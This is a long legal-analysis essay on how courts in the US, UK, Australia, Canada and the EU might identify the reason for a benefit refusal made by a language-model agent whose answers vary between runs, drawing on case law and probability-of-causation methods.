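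The judge had good reason to be concerned about the variation, even though the largest and smallest figures differ by only about 0.3 percent and two human experts could easily be further apart. Once the method is settled, the value of a past investment has one right answer, so at least two of the three figures were wrong by that method. The judge also objected that the expert couldn't say how he got his number, which leaves the other side nothing to cross-examine. The three queries showed that Copilot's answers varied, but three is far too few to measure how much.

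Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta came to see variation in models' answers as useful. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline wanted his insurer to cover a claim about an injury on it. In a separate opinion, Newsom reported that he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing such a trampoline was "landscaping", and that both had said it could be. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom suggested that models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words because they learn from so much everyday writing. Purushothama and colleagues later used a version of the trampoline question in their study of prompt formats.

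Newsom returned to the idea a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if the victim was "physically restrained". The court followed its precedents. Newsom, again writing separately, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The 30 answers differed in length and wording, which unsettled him at first. He then decided that the differences made the exercise more convincing, because 30 people would also define the phrase in slightly different words. He thought the most important thing was that the answers shared a core.

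This is a sensible way to read the answers to the question he asked. He wanted to know how people generally use a phrase, so a spread of answers could be informative, as it is in a survey. He also asked for definitions rather than a verdict on the robber, so the wording could vary without changing anyone's prison sentence. If he had asked whether pointing a gun at a cashier restrains her, and the models had split 18 to 12, he would have had to decide whether a majority was enough.

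The comparison with a survey is imperfect, however, because lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike without any change in how people speak. Thirty matching answers may therefore show only that the provider chose a low temperature. The model's typical answer can also differ from what most people would say, as GPT-4's did about the bath full of paint.

*Weber* and *Deleon* can both be right, because a sum of money has a correct value, while the use of a phrase varies among speakers. The housing claim does not fit either case well. The law may allow either a grant or a refusal, so, unlike with a sum, a split between runs does not prove that either result is a mistake. But the claimant asked the council for a decision, not for an estimate of how a range of officials would decide her claim. A 60 to 40 split gives her a reason to doubt that the council decided it on the merits.

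### Looking to the person behind the program

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide how to judge a company's knowledge when a program made its trades. B2C2 used the program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. A fault on Quoine's side emptied the exchange of normal offers, and the program sold ether for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that they were an obvious mistake. In contract law, this defence depended on whether B2C2 knew that the buyers were mistaken, but nobody at B2C2 was involved when the trades took place.

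The program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input and did only what its programmer had written. Four of the five judges therefore asked what he had known or believed from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set a default price of ten bitcoin for when the program could not see enough offers. He had not chosen it expecting someone to trade by mistake, so Quoine's defence failed. Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

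Making a language model deterministic would not be enough for the majority's method to work. If the council fixed the seed, its programmers would still not know why the claimant lost. The programmer's knowledge was useful in *Quoine* because he had chosen the number ten and could explain the choice. Nobody at the council chose a limit of thirteen weeks, or chose to give weight to the order of two sentences. The council's staff can explain only the parts of the agent that they wrote, mainly the prompt. That was enough in the NEH case, because the officials had written the objectionable criterion into the prompt.

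The dissent's approach would be easier to apply to an agent. A court could ask what a reasonable official would have thought on seeing the claimant's refusal next to the 60 grants on the same file. The court would then judge how the council responded to the output, and would not have to reconstruct a state of mind that no person had. This approach would help only if someone at the council had seen the other runs, or should have looked for them.

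In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered a more basic question, whether a decision can exist without a person's thinking behind it. A tax official had entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter telling a taxpayer that he would owe no more interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said it had never agreed to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never made up his mind to cancel the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the law had to keep up with automated decisions and people should be able to rely on what an authority sends them.

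On the majority's view, the housing claimant's refusal letter might not reflect any decision, because no official considered her file. That could help her, since her claim would still be undecided. But it would seriously harm the tenants whose claims the agent had granted, because they might have no decision to rely on. A legislature can prevent both results by providing that a computer's output counts as the authority's decision, as Australia's social security legislation does, though such a provision doesn't supply a reason for the decision.

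Canadian judges and tribunals have mostly focused on the person or organisation responsible. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit objected to immigration officers' use of a program called Chinook to process applications. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the material, but found that an officer had made the decision. The court considered whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whatever tools the officer had used. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

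The method in *Haghshenas* works if there is an officer whose reasons the court can read. In the housing claim, a court using this method would examine the letter and the file, both of which look reasonable. Reruns would not normally be part of that record. The claimant would first have to persuade the court to look beyond it, as the grant holders did in New York, and she would need some reason to suspect that the letter did not fully explain the decision.

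## Whether the law requires a single reason

Even if the housing claimant persuaded a court to look at all 200 runs, the council could reply that no law requires it to have a single reason for a decision. Courts uphold decisions that officials made for several reasons, and some whose reason nobody knows. The variation in the agent's answers therefore matters only if it breaks a particular legal rule, and the rules differ in what they treat as the reason for a decision.

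### The reason given at the time

US courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a water company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates the securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission let the other preferred shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the new company, but required the managers to give theirs up for the price they had paid plus 4 percent interest. It found no fraud, but said it was applying rules the courts had already made for trustees.

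The U.S. Supreme Court held that the courts had made no such rule for company managers. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court accepted that the Commission could have relied on this experience, but refused to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission hadn't relied on it when it made the order. Justice Black complained in dissent that the Court was only asking for more words. The Commission later gave a new rationale for the same result, and the Court upheld the order when the case returned in 1947.

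Under the *Chenery* rule, a court reviews the ground the agency put on the record and doesn't need to know what any commissioner was thinking. The rule doesn't rest on a general principle that every decision needs one reason. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. Agencies get stricter treatment because Congress has given certain judgments to them alone. If an order depends on such a judgment and the agency hasn't made it, a court can't make it for the agency.

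The council's letter seems to comply, because it gave a ground for the decision at the time, and the 60 grants in other runs don't change that ground. The council has a weaker case that it exercised any judgment, because nobody there has ever considered how long a temporary absence can be.

Sending the case back would also work badly with an agent. If a court found a legal mistake in the refusal letter, human officials would have to think about the court's objection before deciding again. With an agent, the council could rerun the file without considering the objection. The claimant would then have a 60 percent chance of a grant, and would otherwise get a new refusal letter, perhaps without the mistake.

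### When the stated reason is contrived

An agency can put on the record a lawful reason that had nothing to do with its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court thought that the choice was reasonable and that he had adequately explained why he preferred it to the alternatives.

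The internal documents conflicted with the voting rights explanation. Ross had begun working on the citizenship question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get two other offices to request it before Ross approached the Attorney General. The Justice Department then sent a request that Commerce staff had helped to write, and declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

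The U.S. Supreme Court never said what the real reason was. The trial judge had found only that it was unknown and unrelated to the Voting Rights Act, and that was enough. A court can therefore reject a stated reason without identifying the real one. It does need evidence about how the authority decided, and much of the evidence in this case concerned what one man wanted. But the Court described the fault as a mismatch between the explanation and the process shown in the record, and a court could find such a mismatch even where no single person was in charge.

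The ruling has limits that would help the council. The Court said that an agency's stated reasons don't fail merely because it also had unstated ones. So if the length of the claimant's absence influenced the agent, it wouldn't be enough for her to show that the order of two sentences did too. But the Court had policy decisions in mind, where unstated political considerations are normal and often legitimate, and sentence order would be hard to defend as a consideration of that kind. Her case would be much stronger if tests showed that the agent refused three-week absences as often as eleven-week ones, because then the only reason given in the letter would have had no effect.

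The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* compares this kind of gap between a model's explanation and the actual basis for its decision to pretext. The comparison is only partly right, because Ross's staff looked for an explanation after he had made up his mind, whereas an agent that reasons before it answers may not have settled on an outcome first. Still, the Court wanted agencies to offer genuine justifications so that judges and the public could examine them, and a false explanation defeats that purpose even if no one intended to deceive.

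Getting the evidence may be harder than making the argument. US courts normally look only at the agency's own record and require a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before letting anyone question officials about their thinking. The claimant has no evidence of bad faith, but if she had access to the same model, prompt and settings, she could rerun the agent without questioning anyone.

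### The actual path of reasoning

In *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, used wording that seems to require a true account of how a decision was made. Eyup Kocak, a worker, had hurt his neck in 1996 and claimed compensation in 2009. A lower court referred the medical questions to a panel of three doctors. They concluded that he had suffered only a soft-tissue injury, that it had healed, and that his present condition was unrelated to it. Kocak complained that their six-page statement didn't explain why they disagreed with his own doctors.

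The High Court held that the statement had to set out "the actual path of reasoning" by which the panel reached its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel had made an error of law. The panel didn't have to explain why it had not reached some other opinion. Its statement met this standard.

In practice the standard is less demanding than it sounds. Kocak argued that the accident might have injured his spine as well as the soft tissue, and that the panel hadn't dealt with this. The High Court of Australia held that the panel had implicitly found that he suffered only the soft-tissue injury. The judges inferred this missing step in the panel's reasoning from the conclusions before and after it. They also didn't ask whether the three doctors had reasoned in the same way. They treated the joint statement as the reasoning of one decision-maker, although three people had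 to agree to it, possibly for different reasons.

The duty also came from the statute that set up the panels. Australian common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for decisions made under a statute, so some authorities needn't give any. The Australian Government Solicitor's *High Court discusses principles relating to a duty to give reasons* (2013) advised federal agencies that much of the judgment was relevant to them, but the standard would vary between statutes.

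If such a duty applied to the council, the council could say that the refusing run had one path, which the log records, and that it needn't explain grants the agent made in other runs. The claimant could reply by citing the High Court's statement that other doctors' opinions might, in a suitable case, support an inference that a panel's reasoning included steps missing from its statement. Reruns could support the same inference. If swapping two sentences regularly changes the outcome, their order probably played some part in refusals, and the letters don't mention it. In Australian and English law, taking account of something irrelevant can be an error of law, so the omission would hide the kind of error that the statement is supposed to reveal. Even so, reruns could make it likely, but not certain, that sentence order affected the claimant's own run.

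The council could reduce the problem by designing the agent differently. Pesch describes two arrangements for drafting decisions. In one, the model writes the decision freely and so also determines the outcome. In the other, a separate component determines the outcome and the model only writes the explanation. If that component were a simple program that applied a thirteen-week limit, the letter could accurately state how the outcome was reached in every case, however much its wording varied.

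EU law similarly requires an authority to disclose its reasoning clearly and unequivocally. According to Pesch, an authority can explain less when its decision follows its consistent practice. The council couldn't fairly rely on this rule, because its practice on this same file is inconsistent.

### Several reasons at once

Even a simple legal decision usually depends on more than one reason. In an example from Pesch, a data protection authority fines a company for using someone's data without a legal basis. The person's consent was invalid because the company obtained it through a pre-ticked box, and no other legal basis applied. Each of these steps is necessary to the decision, and "the reason" is a convenient name for whichever one is in dispute.

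Courts have more difficulty when a lawful reason and an unlawful one support the same result. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew a teacher's contract. Doyle had argued with cafeteria staff, made an obscene gesture at two girls, and called a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. The superintendent's letter mentioned the gesture and the call. The call was protected speech, and the trial court reinstated Doyle because it had played a substantial part in the board's decision.

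The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the board should have had the chance to prove that it would probably have let him go anyway. Under this rule, a decision can have two real reasons. The court considers what the board would have done without the call, so it doesn't need to know how the members weighed the two reasons or whether they all weighed them alike.

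Doyle had no tenure, so the board could have dismissed him for no reason at all. Some decisions need no reason, but a particular reason can still make them unlawful. An agent that made such decisions at random would be no more open to legal challenge than a board that declined to explain itself, provided that the forbidden reason didn't change the odds. A benefit claim is different because a tenant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money.

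Fleming's *Mt. Healthy, Causation and Affirmative Defenses* recounts how the Supreme Court later extended the *Mt. Healthy* test to employment discrimination in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Congress changed the rule in 1991. An employer is now liable if sex or race was a motivating factor, and proof that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the employee can recover.

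In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so because of sex. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Court, applied the test of changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. He stressed that an event can have several causes of this kind. For example, a crash may happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. An employer therefore can't avoid liability by naming another fact that also contributed to the firing.

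The council could apply these tests to its agent by changing the fact and rerunning the file. However, the tests assume that the decision either would or wouldn't have changed, and changing the fact may only make an agent somewhat more likely to refuse. The tests would also help the housing claimant only if the fact that made a difference were a protected one, such as her sex or national origin, rather than something like the order of two sentences.

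When a decision has mixed reasons, English courts look at its purposes. In *Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway* (1905), a local authority had built underground lavatories with entrances on both sides of a street, so people could also use them to cross. A railway company objected that the authority had really wanted a subway, which it had no power to build. The House of Lords upheld the scheme because the lavatories were its main purpose. Later judges have sometimes been stricter. In 1985 the High Court considered an education authority's decision to run a publicity campaign. The authority wanted to inform the public, which was lawful, and to win support for its own views, which was not. The court held the decision unlawful because the improper purpose had materially influenced it.

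Under either version of the test, a court must make a finding about the authority's aims, which it can usually do from minutes, reports and the scheme itself. The council's aim in using the agent was presumably to decide claims cheaply and correctly. That aim is the same whatever the agent decides in a particular run, so variation between runs would make little difference to a purpose test.

### Juries and panels

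American criminal juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts. In *Griffin v. United States* (1991), prosecutors charged a woman with a conspiracy that had two aims, obstructing the tax authorities and obstructing the drug enforcement agency. The evidence connected her only with the first. The jury found her guilty without saying which aim it relied on, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court assumed that jurors can tell which of two accusations the evidence supports. It doesn't make this assumption when one of the grounds is legally invalid, because jurors can't be expected to notice that.

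Suppose the council's agent refused a claim in every run. In some runs its reason was that the absence was too long, and in others that the tenant had moved in with her mother, which nothing in the file supported. The refusal would stand under *Griffin*. But that ruling depends on trusting a jury to reject an accusation that has no evidence behind it, and the council would have to show by testing that its agent could be trusted to do the same.

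The Supreme Court also allows jurors to disagree about how a defendant committed a crime. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the prosecution argued that a man was guilty of first-degree murder either because he had planned the killing or because he had killed during a robbery. The Court upheld the conviction even though the jurors had not been required to agree on which. But in *Richardson v. United States* (1999), the Court held that jurors who convict someone of running a continuing criminal enterprise must agree on which particular crimes made up the series.

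These cases support a decision-maker that reaches one outcome for varying reasons, but they help much less when the outcome itself varies. A jury with seven members for conviction and five for acquittal reaches no verdict, whereas the council sends out a refusal even though most runs would have granted the claim.

The council could reply that a run is more like a whole jury than like a juror. Courts accept that chance decides who sits on a jury and that another jury might have acquitted, and they don't set aside convictions for that reason. This is probably the best legal argument for tolerating the agent's variation. But defendants have other protections when a jury gives no reasons. The lawyers can question and reject jurors, the judge instructs them on the law, and in most American criminal trials they must all agree. The housing claimant gets a single run of an agent that nobody instructed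 on what "temporary" means.

A decision by several judges can also lack a common reason, even when all of them explain their votes. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue people from the states in federal court. Three of the five thought Congress could allow this even though Washington isn't a state, but six justices disagreed. The other two thought Washington counted as a state for this purpose, but seven justices disagreed. The law was upheld even though a majority rejected each argument for it.

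The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied a related problem called the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three officials decide the housing claim together, and the tenant qualifies only if the flat is still her home and her absence was temporary. Anna thinks both conditions are met, Ben thinks only the first is, and Carla thinks only the second is. The claim fails by two votes to one if they vote on the result, but it succeeds if they vote on each condition separately, because each passes by two votes to one.

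A council that combined several runs of its agent would face the same choice. If it followed the majority outcome, it could refuse a claim even though, for each condition, most runs had classed it as satisfied. The members of a panel of officials can agree on a voting procedure beforehand, and each can explain and stand by a vote. A council that wanted to treat runs as votes would have to adopt such a procedure itself.

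### Looking into an official's mind

The strongest legal barrier to finding the operative reason is the protection courts give to officials' thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the agents' lawyers question him about how he reached his decision, including how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because a judge cannot be, and an official who decides a case deserves the same respect.

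In 1936, earlier in the same dispute, the Court had said that the person who decides a case must also hear it, meaning he must consider the evidence and arguments. Together the two rulings require an official to think about the case, but courts usually presume that he did. They treat his stated reason as his reason unless they find cause for doubt in the record.

The Regulatory Review explains that courts check procedures as a substitute for checking officials' thoughts. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets certain air quality limits, but no court can be sure that nobody there thought about it. The article argues against accepting the same substitute for AI, because agencies have to rely on imperfect humans but don't have to use AI. It adds that officials swear an oath and have legal protection if they speak candidly.

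A simpler objection to extending *Morgan* to an agent is that the rule protects officials from a damaging intrusion into their work, and rerunning a model does not intrude on anyone. It takes computing time and raises some difficulty over confidential files. The staff who wrote the council's prompt could still claim the protection for their own deliberations.

Australian courts sometimes look more closely. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) uses *Tickner v Chapman* as its main example. The case concerned a development near a place that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider the representations people had made, and he had relied on a summary. The Federal Court held that he had to know what they said and apply his own mind to them. This test depends on what one person knew and considered, but it doesn't require him to have had a single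 reason, since he could have given the representations whatever weight he thought right once he had understood them.

Pasquale wants courts to revive such duties so that officials don't sign whatever a model drafts. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, a human referee reviews each of the model's recommendations, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. An American court would normally presume that the referee had thought about the case. Pasquale notes that US law emphasises explanation while Australian law emphasises consideration, and a model is good at producing explanations.

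British and Australian courts also limit how consistent an official with discretion may be. He may follow a policy, but not so rigidly that he ignores what is special about a case. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's suggestion that people could use this rule to challenge officials who rely too heavily on technology. If the law gave the council discretion over long absences, an agent that refused everyone after thirteen weeks, whatever the reason for the absence, could be unlawful because its criterion was so determinate. Random variation in its answers wouldn't fix this, since the rule requires attention to the claimant's circumstances.

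### Rules for automated decisions

The majority in *Pintarich*, the Australian case about the tax office's computer-generated letter, went further than *Tickner* and held that there is normally no decision without a mental process. The test is only whether somebody reached a conclusion, so a person with several reasons, or poor ones, would pass it. The council's agent fails it, but so would an agent that gave the same answer in all 200 runs, so variation between runs doesn't matter under this test.

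Some rules in European law apply regardless of what anyone was thinking. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data in the assessment. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough, because she might not understand it. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

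On this approach, the reason is the method that turned her data into the outcome. The ruling concerned explanations of fully automated decisions, and the council's refusal would count as one if the council were in the EU. To describe its procedure honestly, the council would have to say that the program draws words at random and that the draws can decide a claim like hers. It would find the "principles" harder to supply. If the grant rate falls steadily as absences get longer, the council can truthfully give that as a principle, but if no rule predicts the agent's decisions, it can describe only the procedure.

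Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Article 86 refers to the system's role and to "main elements" in the plural, so it doesn't oblige the council to find one operative reason.

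The Act originally set the right in Article 86 to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. A claimant therefore can't safely rely on it before December 2027, even if its own start date has not changed.

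### Which rules a varying agent can satisfy

Few of these rules require a single reason for a decision, and most don't require a fact about one mind. The table sorts them by whether an agent could comply if it decided the same file differently on different runs.

| Rule | What the court treats as the reason | Does it need a fact about one mind? | Could a varying agent comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
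| *Chenery* | The ground given at the time | No | Yes, if the ground is lawful and the authority exercised its judgment |
| English purpose tests | The authority's main or influential purpose | No | Yes |
| *Griffin* and *Schad* | Any of several acceptable grounds | No | Yes for varying reasons, but the rules were made for juries |
| *Morgan* | The stated reason, which the court presumes to be genuine | No, the court presumes it | Yes, if the presumption extends to agents |
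| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Yes |
| *Tickner* and *Pintarich* | No particular reason, but a person's own consideration or conclusion | Yes | No, and neither could a consistent agent |
| Equal treatment | A justification for treating like cases differently | No | Probably not |
| *Department of Commerce* | A stated reason that fits how the authority decided | Not always | Depends on the description |
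| *Wingfoot* | The actual path of reasoning | Not for a panel | Depends on the description |
| *Mt. Healthy* and *Bostock* | A factor without which the outcome would have changed | No | Depends on the description |
| C-203/22 | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | No | Depends on the description |

For the last four, it matters whether "the reason" means what the agent generally responds to or what settled the claimant's own run. If long absences sharply lower the grant rate, the sentence "eleven weeks is too long" describes a real tendency of the agent, and a court could accept it as a genuine ground and a fair statement of principle. But as the 60 grants show, the length of her absence can't by itself explain why this run ended in a refusal. Courts have had little need to separate these two meanings for human officials, because nobody can rerun their decisions.

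Equal treatment looks like the claimant's best argument, since she could make it without proving why the agent refused her. Under the EU and German rules that Pesch describes, a random draw is a poor justification for unequal treatment. The argument is weaker in English law, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* (2018) that equal treatment is not a separate ground of review and that unequal treatment matters only if it is irrational or otherwise unlawful. In either system, the council would object that the 60 grants were tests and that no other tenant received them. She would have a better comparison if the council's files included a real case in which the agent had made a grant to someone who had been away for eleven weeks for much the same reason.

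## Ways a court could describe the reason for a model's decision

Several legal rules depend on what a court takes the reason for a decision to be. For the housing refusal, a court could name the council's own reason, accept the reason given in the letter, look for factors that change how often the agent refuses, treat the refusal as the result of a lottery, or conclude that there was no reason.

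To compare these descriptions, suppose the claimant's file, in wording A, includes a note that she missed an appointment at the housing office while she was nursing her mother. The note has no bearing on whether her absence was temporary. The agent refuses the claim in 40 out of 100 runs with the note in the file, and in 15 out of 100 when the note is deleted and nothing else is changed.

### The council's own reason

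A court could attribute the reason for the refusal to the council, because the council chose the model, wrote the prompt and sent out the result. The judge in the NEH case reasoned this way about the cancelled grants. Ascher concludes from the ruling that a language model is a tool, and that agencies are wrong to treat one as a source of authority and expertise.

This settles who must answer for the refusal, but the council's prompt contains no criterion, unlike the DOGE officials' prompt, which did contain one. If nobody at the council has a view on how long a temporary absence can be, a court looking for the council's reason will find only that the council trusted its agent.

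The court could then ask whether that trust was justified. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis draw on US cases in which courts made agencies explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. They conclude that an agency that uses a language model to write regulations must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. Approving the output without this explanation would, in their view, be arbitrary. They criticize a DOGE plan that gave a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal regulations.

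Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, puts more weight on testing. He thinks an agency may rely on a tool if it can show that the tool does a job better than people, and that deliberately not using such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary. Testing works for tasks that an agency repeats often, because the agency can compare the tool's results with human decisions or known outcomes, but it doesn't work for a one-off choice such as a national limit on ozone.

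Housing claims are a repeated task, so the council's agent could pass his test. But a test of average accuracy could miss the claimant's problem, because an agent that decided 97 percent of claims correctly might do better than the council's staff and still decide the other 3 percent by chance. And if the law allows either outcome on her file, there is no correct answer to test the agent against.

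Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that courts should examine an agency's use of AI more closely if the statute leaves a lot to the agency's judgment, if the AI does substantive work instead of summarising documents, or if the subject affects people's rights or safety. Their proposal, like that of Ascher and Lewis, is about making regulations, but it applies easily to individual decisions too. The council's agent decides by itself whether a tenant gets help with her rent, so it would deserve close scrutiny even though the law on absences leaves little open except the meaning of "temporary".

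Procedural duties like these can help make up for not understanding why a delegate decided as it did, a lesson Caputo (2025) draws from administrative law in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. Careful testing makes a wrong refusal less likely, but proof that the council tested its agent carefully doesn't explain to the claimant why her claim was refused.

### The reason the agent wrote

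A court could instead review the reason the agent wrote in the run that decided the claim, which was that eleven weeks is too long to be temporary. The claimant would not need an expert, and the court would treat the agent's letter much as it treats an official's.

The letter may still leave out the agent's actual reason. Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review that an agency relying on a model's recommendation also relies on any legally excluded factor the model used, even if the agency doesn't know about it. His example is a recruiting tool Amazon tried to build, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers tried to correct this bias but gave up because they couldn't guarantee that no other bias remained. Similarly, all 40 of the council's refusal letters could mention only the length of the absence and leave out the note about the missed appointment,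 which more than doubles the refusal rate.

The letter could still commit the council to the reason it gives, whatever produced the letter. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason commits people, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases it covers in the same way. A council that writes "eleven weeks is too long" would have to refuse the next tenant who stays away for eleven weeks in similar circumstances, or explain why it decided differently.

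This is a good reason for courts to hold authorities to their letters. The council's agent, however, doesn't keep the commitment. It grants the same claim in most runs and has no record of what it wrote before. The council could keep the commitment itself by checking new decisions against old letters, but then its staff would be supplying the consistency.

### Whatever changes the refusal rate

An expert who can rerun the agent doesn't have to rely on the letter. Deleting the note lowers the refusal rate from 40 to 15 percent, so the note affects the agent's decisions. The claimant will want to know whether the agent refused her claim because of the note.

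Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without some factor, given that both the factor and the outcome occurred. If r₁ is the refusal rate with the note and r₀ the rate without it, this probability is

at least (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (40 − 15) / 40 = 62.5 percent

at most min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁ = 40 / 40 = 100 percent.

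A hypothetical example shows where these limits come from. Suppose the agent could use each of 100 sets of random draws twice, once with the note in the file and once without, and that it refuses on 40 sets with the note but only 15 without it. Even if all 15 are among the 40, the other 25 refusals, or 62.5 percent of the 40, depended on the note. If none of the 15 are among the 40, all 40 refusals depended on it.

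| How the draws match up | Refused either way | Refused only with the note | Refused only without it | Granted either way | Refusals that needed the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much overlap as possible | 15 | 25 | 0 | 60 | 62.5% |
| No connection between the two results | 6 | 34 | 9 | 51 | 85% |
| No overlap | 0 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 100% |

Ordinary reruns can't distinguish these possibilities, because the refusal rates are the same in every row. Each run uses a new set of draws, either with the note or without it, so nobody sees what result the same draws would have produced in the other version. The true figure would be exactly 62.5 percent if the note could never turn a refusal into a grant, which is plausible but not certain. In some runs the agent might take the missed appointment as evidence that she was with her mother, and grant the claim because of it.

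The calculation also requires that nothing else affecting the outcome varies with the note. Reruns meet this condition because the expert changes only the note. Comparing real tenants who missed appointments with those who didn't would not meet it, since their claims could differ in other ways.

Tian and Pearl show that records of real cases can sometimes settle what an experiment leaves open. In their invented lawsuit, a drug raises the death rate in a trial only from 14 to 16 per thousand. But the trial and the records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug together prove that every user who died would have lived without it. The records help because patients' choices were related to their health. The council's files can't help, because the agent makes its random draws after someone writes the file, so whether the file contains a note is unrelated to the draws.

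A court might not need certainty. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubled the risk, which is a cautious way of asking whether the exposure was more likely than not the cause. The note multiplies the refusal rate by about 2.7, so the claimant would pass this test. But with 100 runs of each version, the margin of error around the 62.5 percent is about 37 to 78 percent, so she would need more runs to be confident of passing. With 1,000 runs of each, it would be about 56 to 68 percent.

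Other factors could pass the same test. If shortening the absence to three weeks cut the refusal rate from 40 to 5 percent, the length of the absence was necessary for at least 87.5 percent of the refusals. The note was necessary for at least 62.5 percent. Together these shares exceed 100 percent by 50, so at least half of the refusals needed both the long absence and the note. In those runs, the letter would give one real reason and leave out another. A court can use the refusal rate to learn what the agent responds to, but the law has to determine which of those factors the agent may use, and what happens when it uses a lawful and an unlawful one together.

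### Rerunning with the same random draws

The two-way test in the table is possible if the council has stored the right information. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that stores the state of the random number generator at every token. The method can then change part of a text and generate the rest with the same random numbers, whereas an ordinary rerun would use new ones.

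For an agent that answers in one word, the random number used to choose the answer could settle whether the note caused the refusal. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and refuses the claim if the number is below the refusal probability, which is 0.40 with the note and 0.15 without it. If the claimant's run drew 0.30, she lost because of the note, since 0.30 is below 0.40 but above 0.15. If it drew 0.10, she would have lost either way.

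The answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into words. A different program might refuse on numbers below 0.40 when the note is there and on numbers above 0.85 when it isn't. The refusal rates would be the same, but none of the refusals made with the note would have happened without it. Chatzi and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the words' scores because this method keeps the original word unless the change makes that word less likely relative to another. If the council's software used this method when it decided the claim, the rerun shows what that software would have done without the note. If an expert applies the method afterwards to a run that other software produced, the answer depends partly on the expert's choice of method.

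Without stored states, an expert could try to infer the random numbers from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to do this, but many different numbers could have produced the same words. In the one-word example, a refusal shows only that the number was below 0.40. The method would therefore give a 62.5 percent chance that the note was necessary, which is the lower limit the claimant already had.

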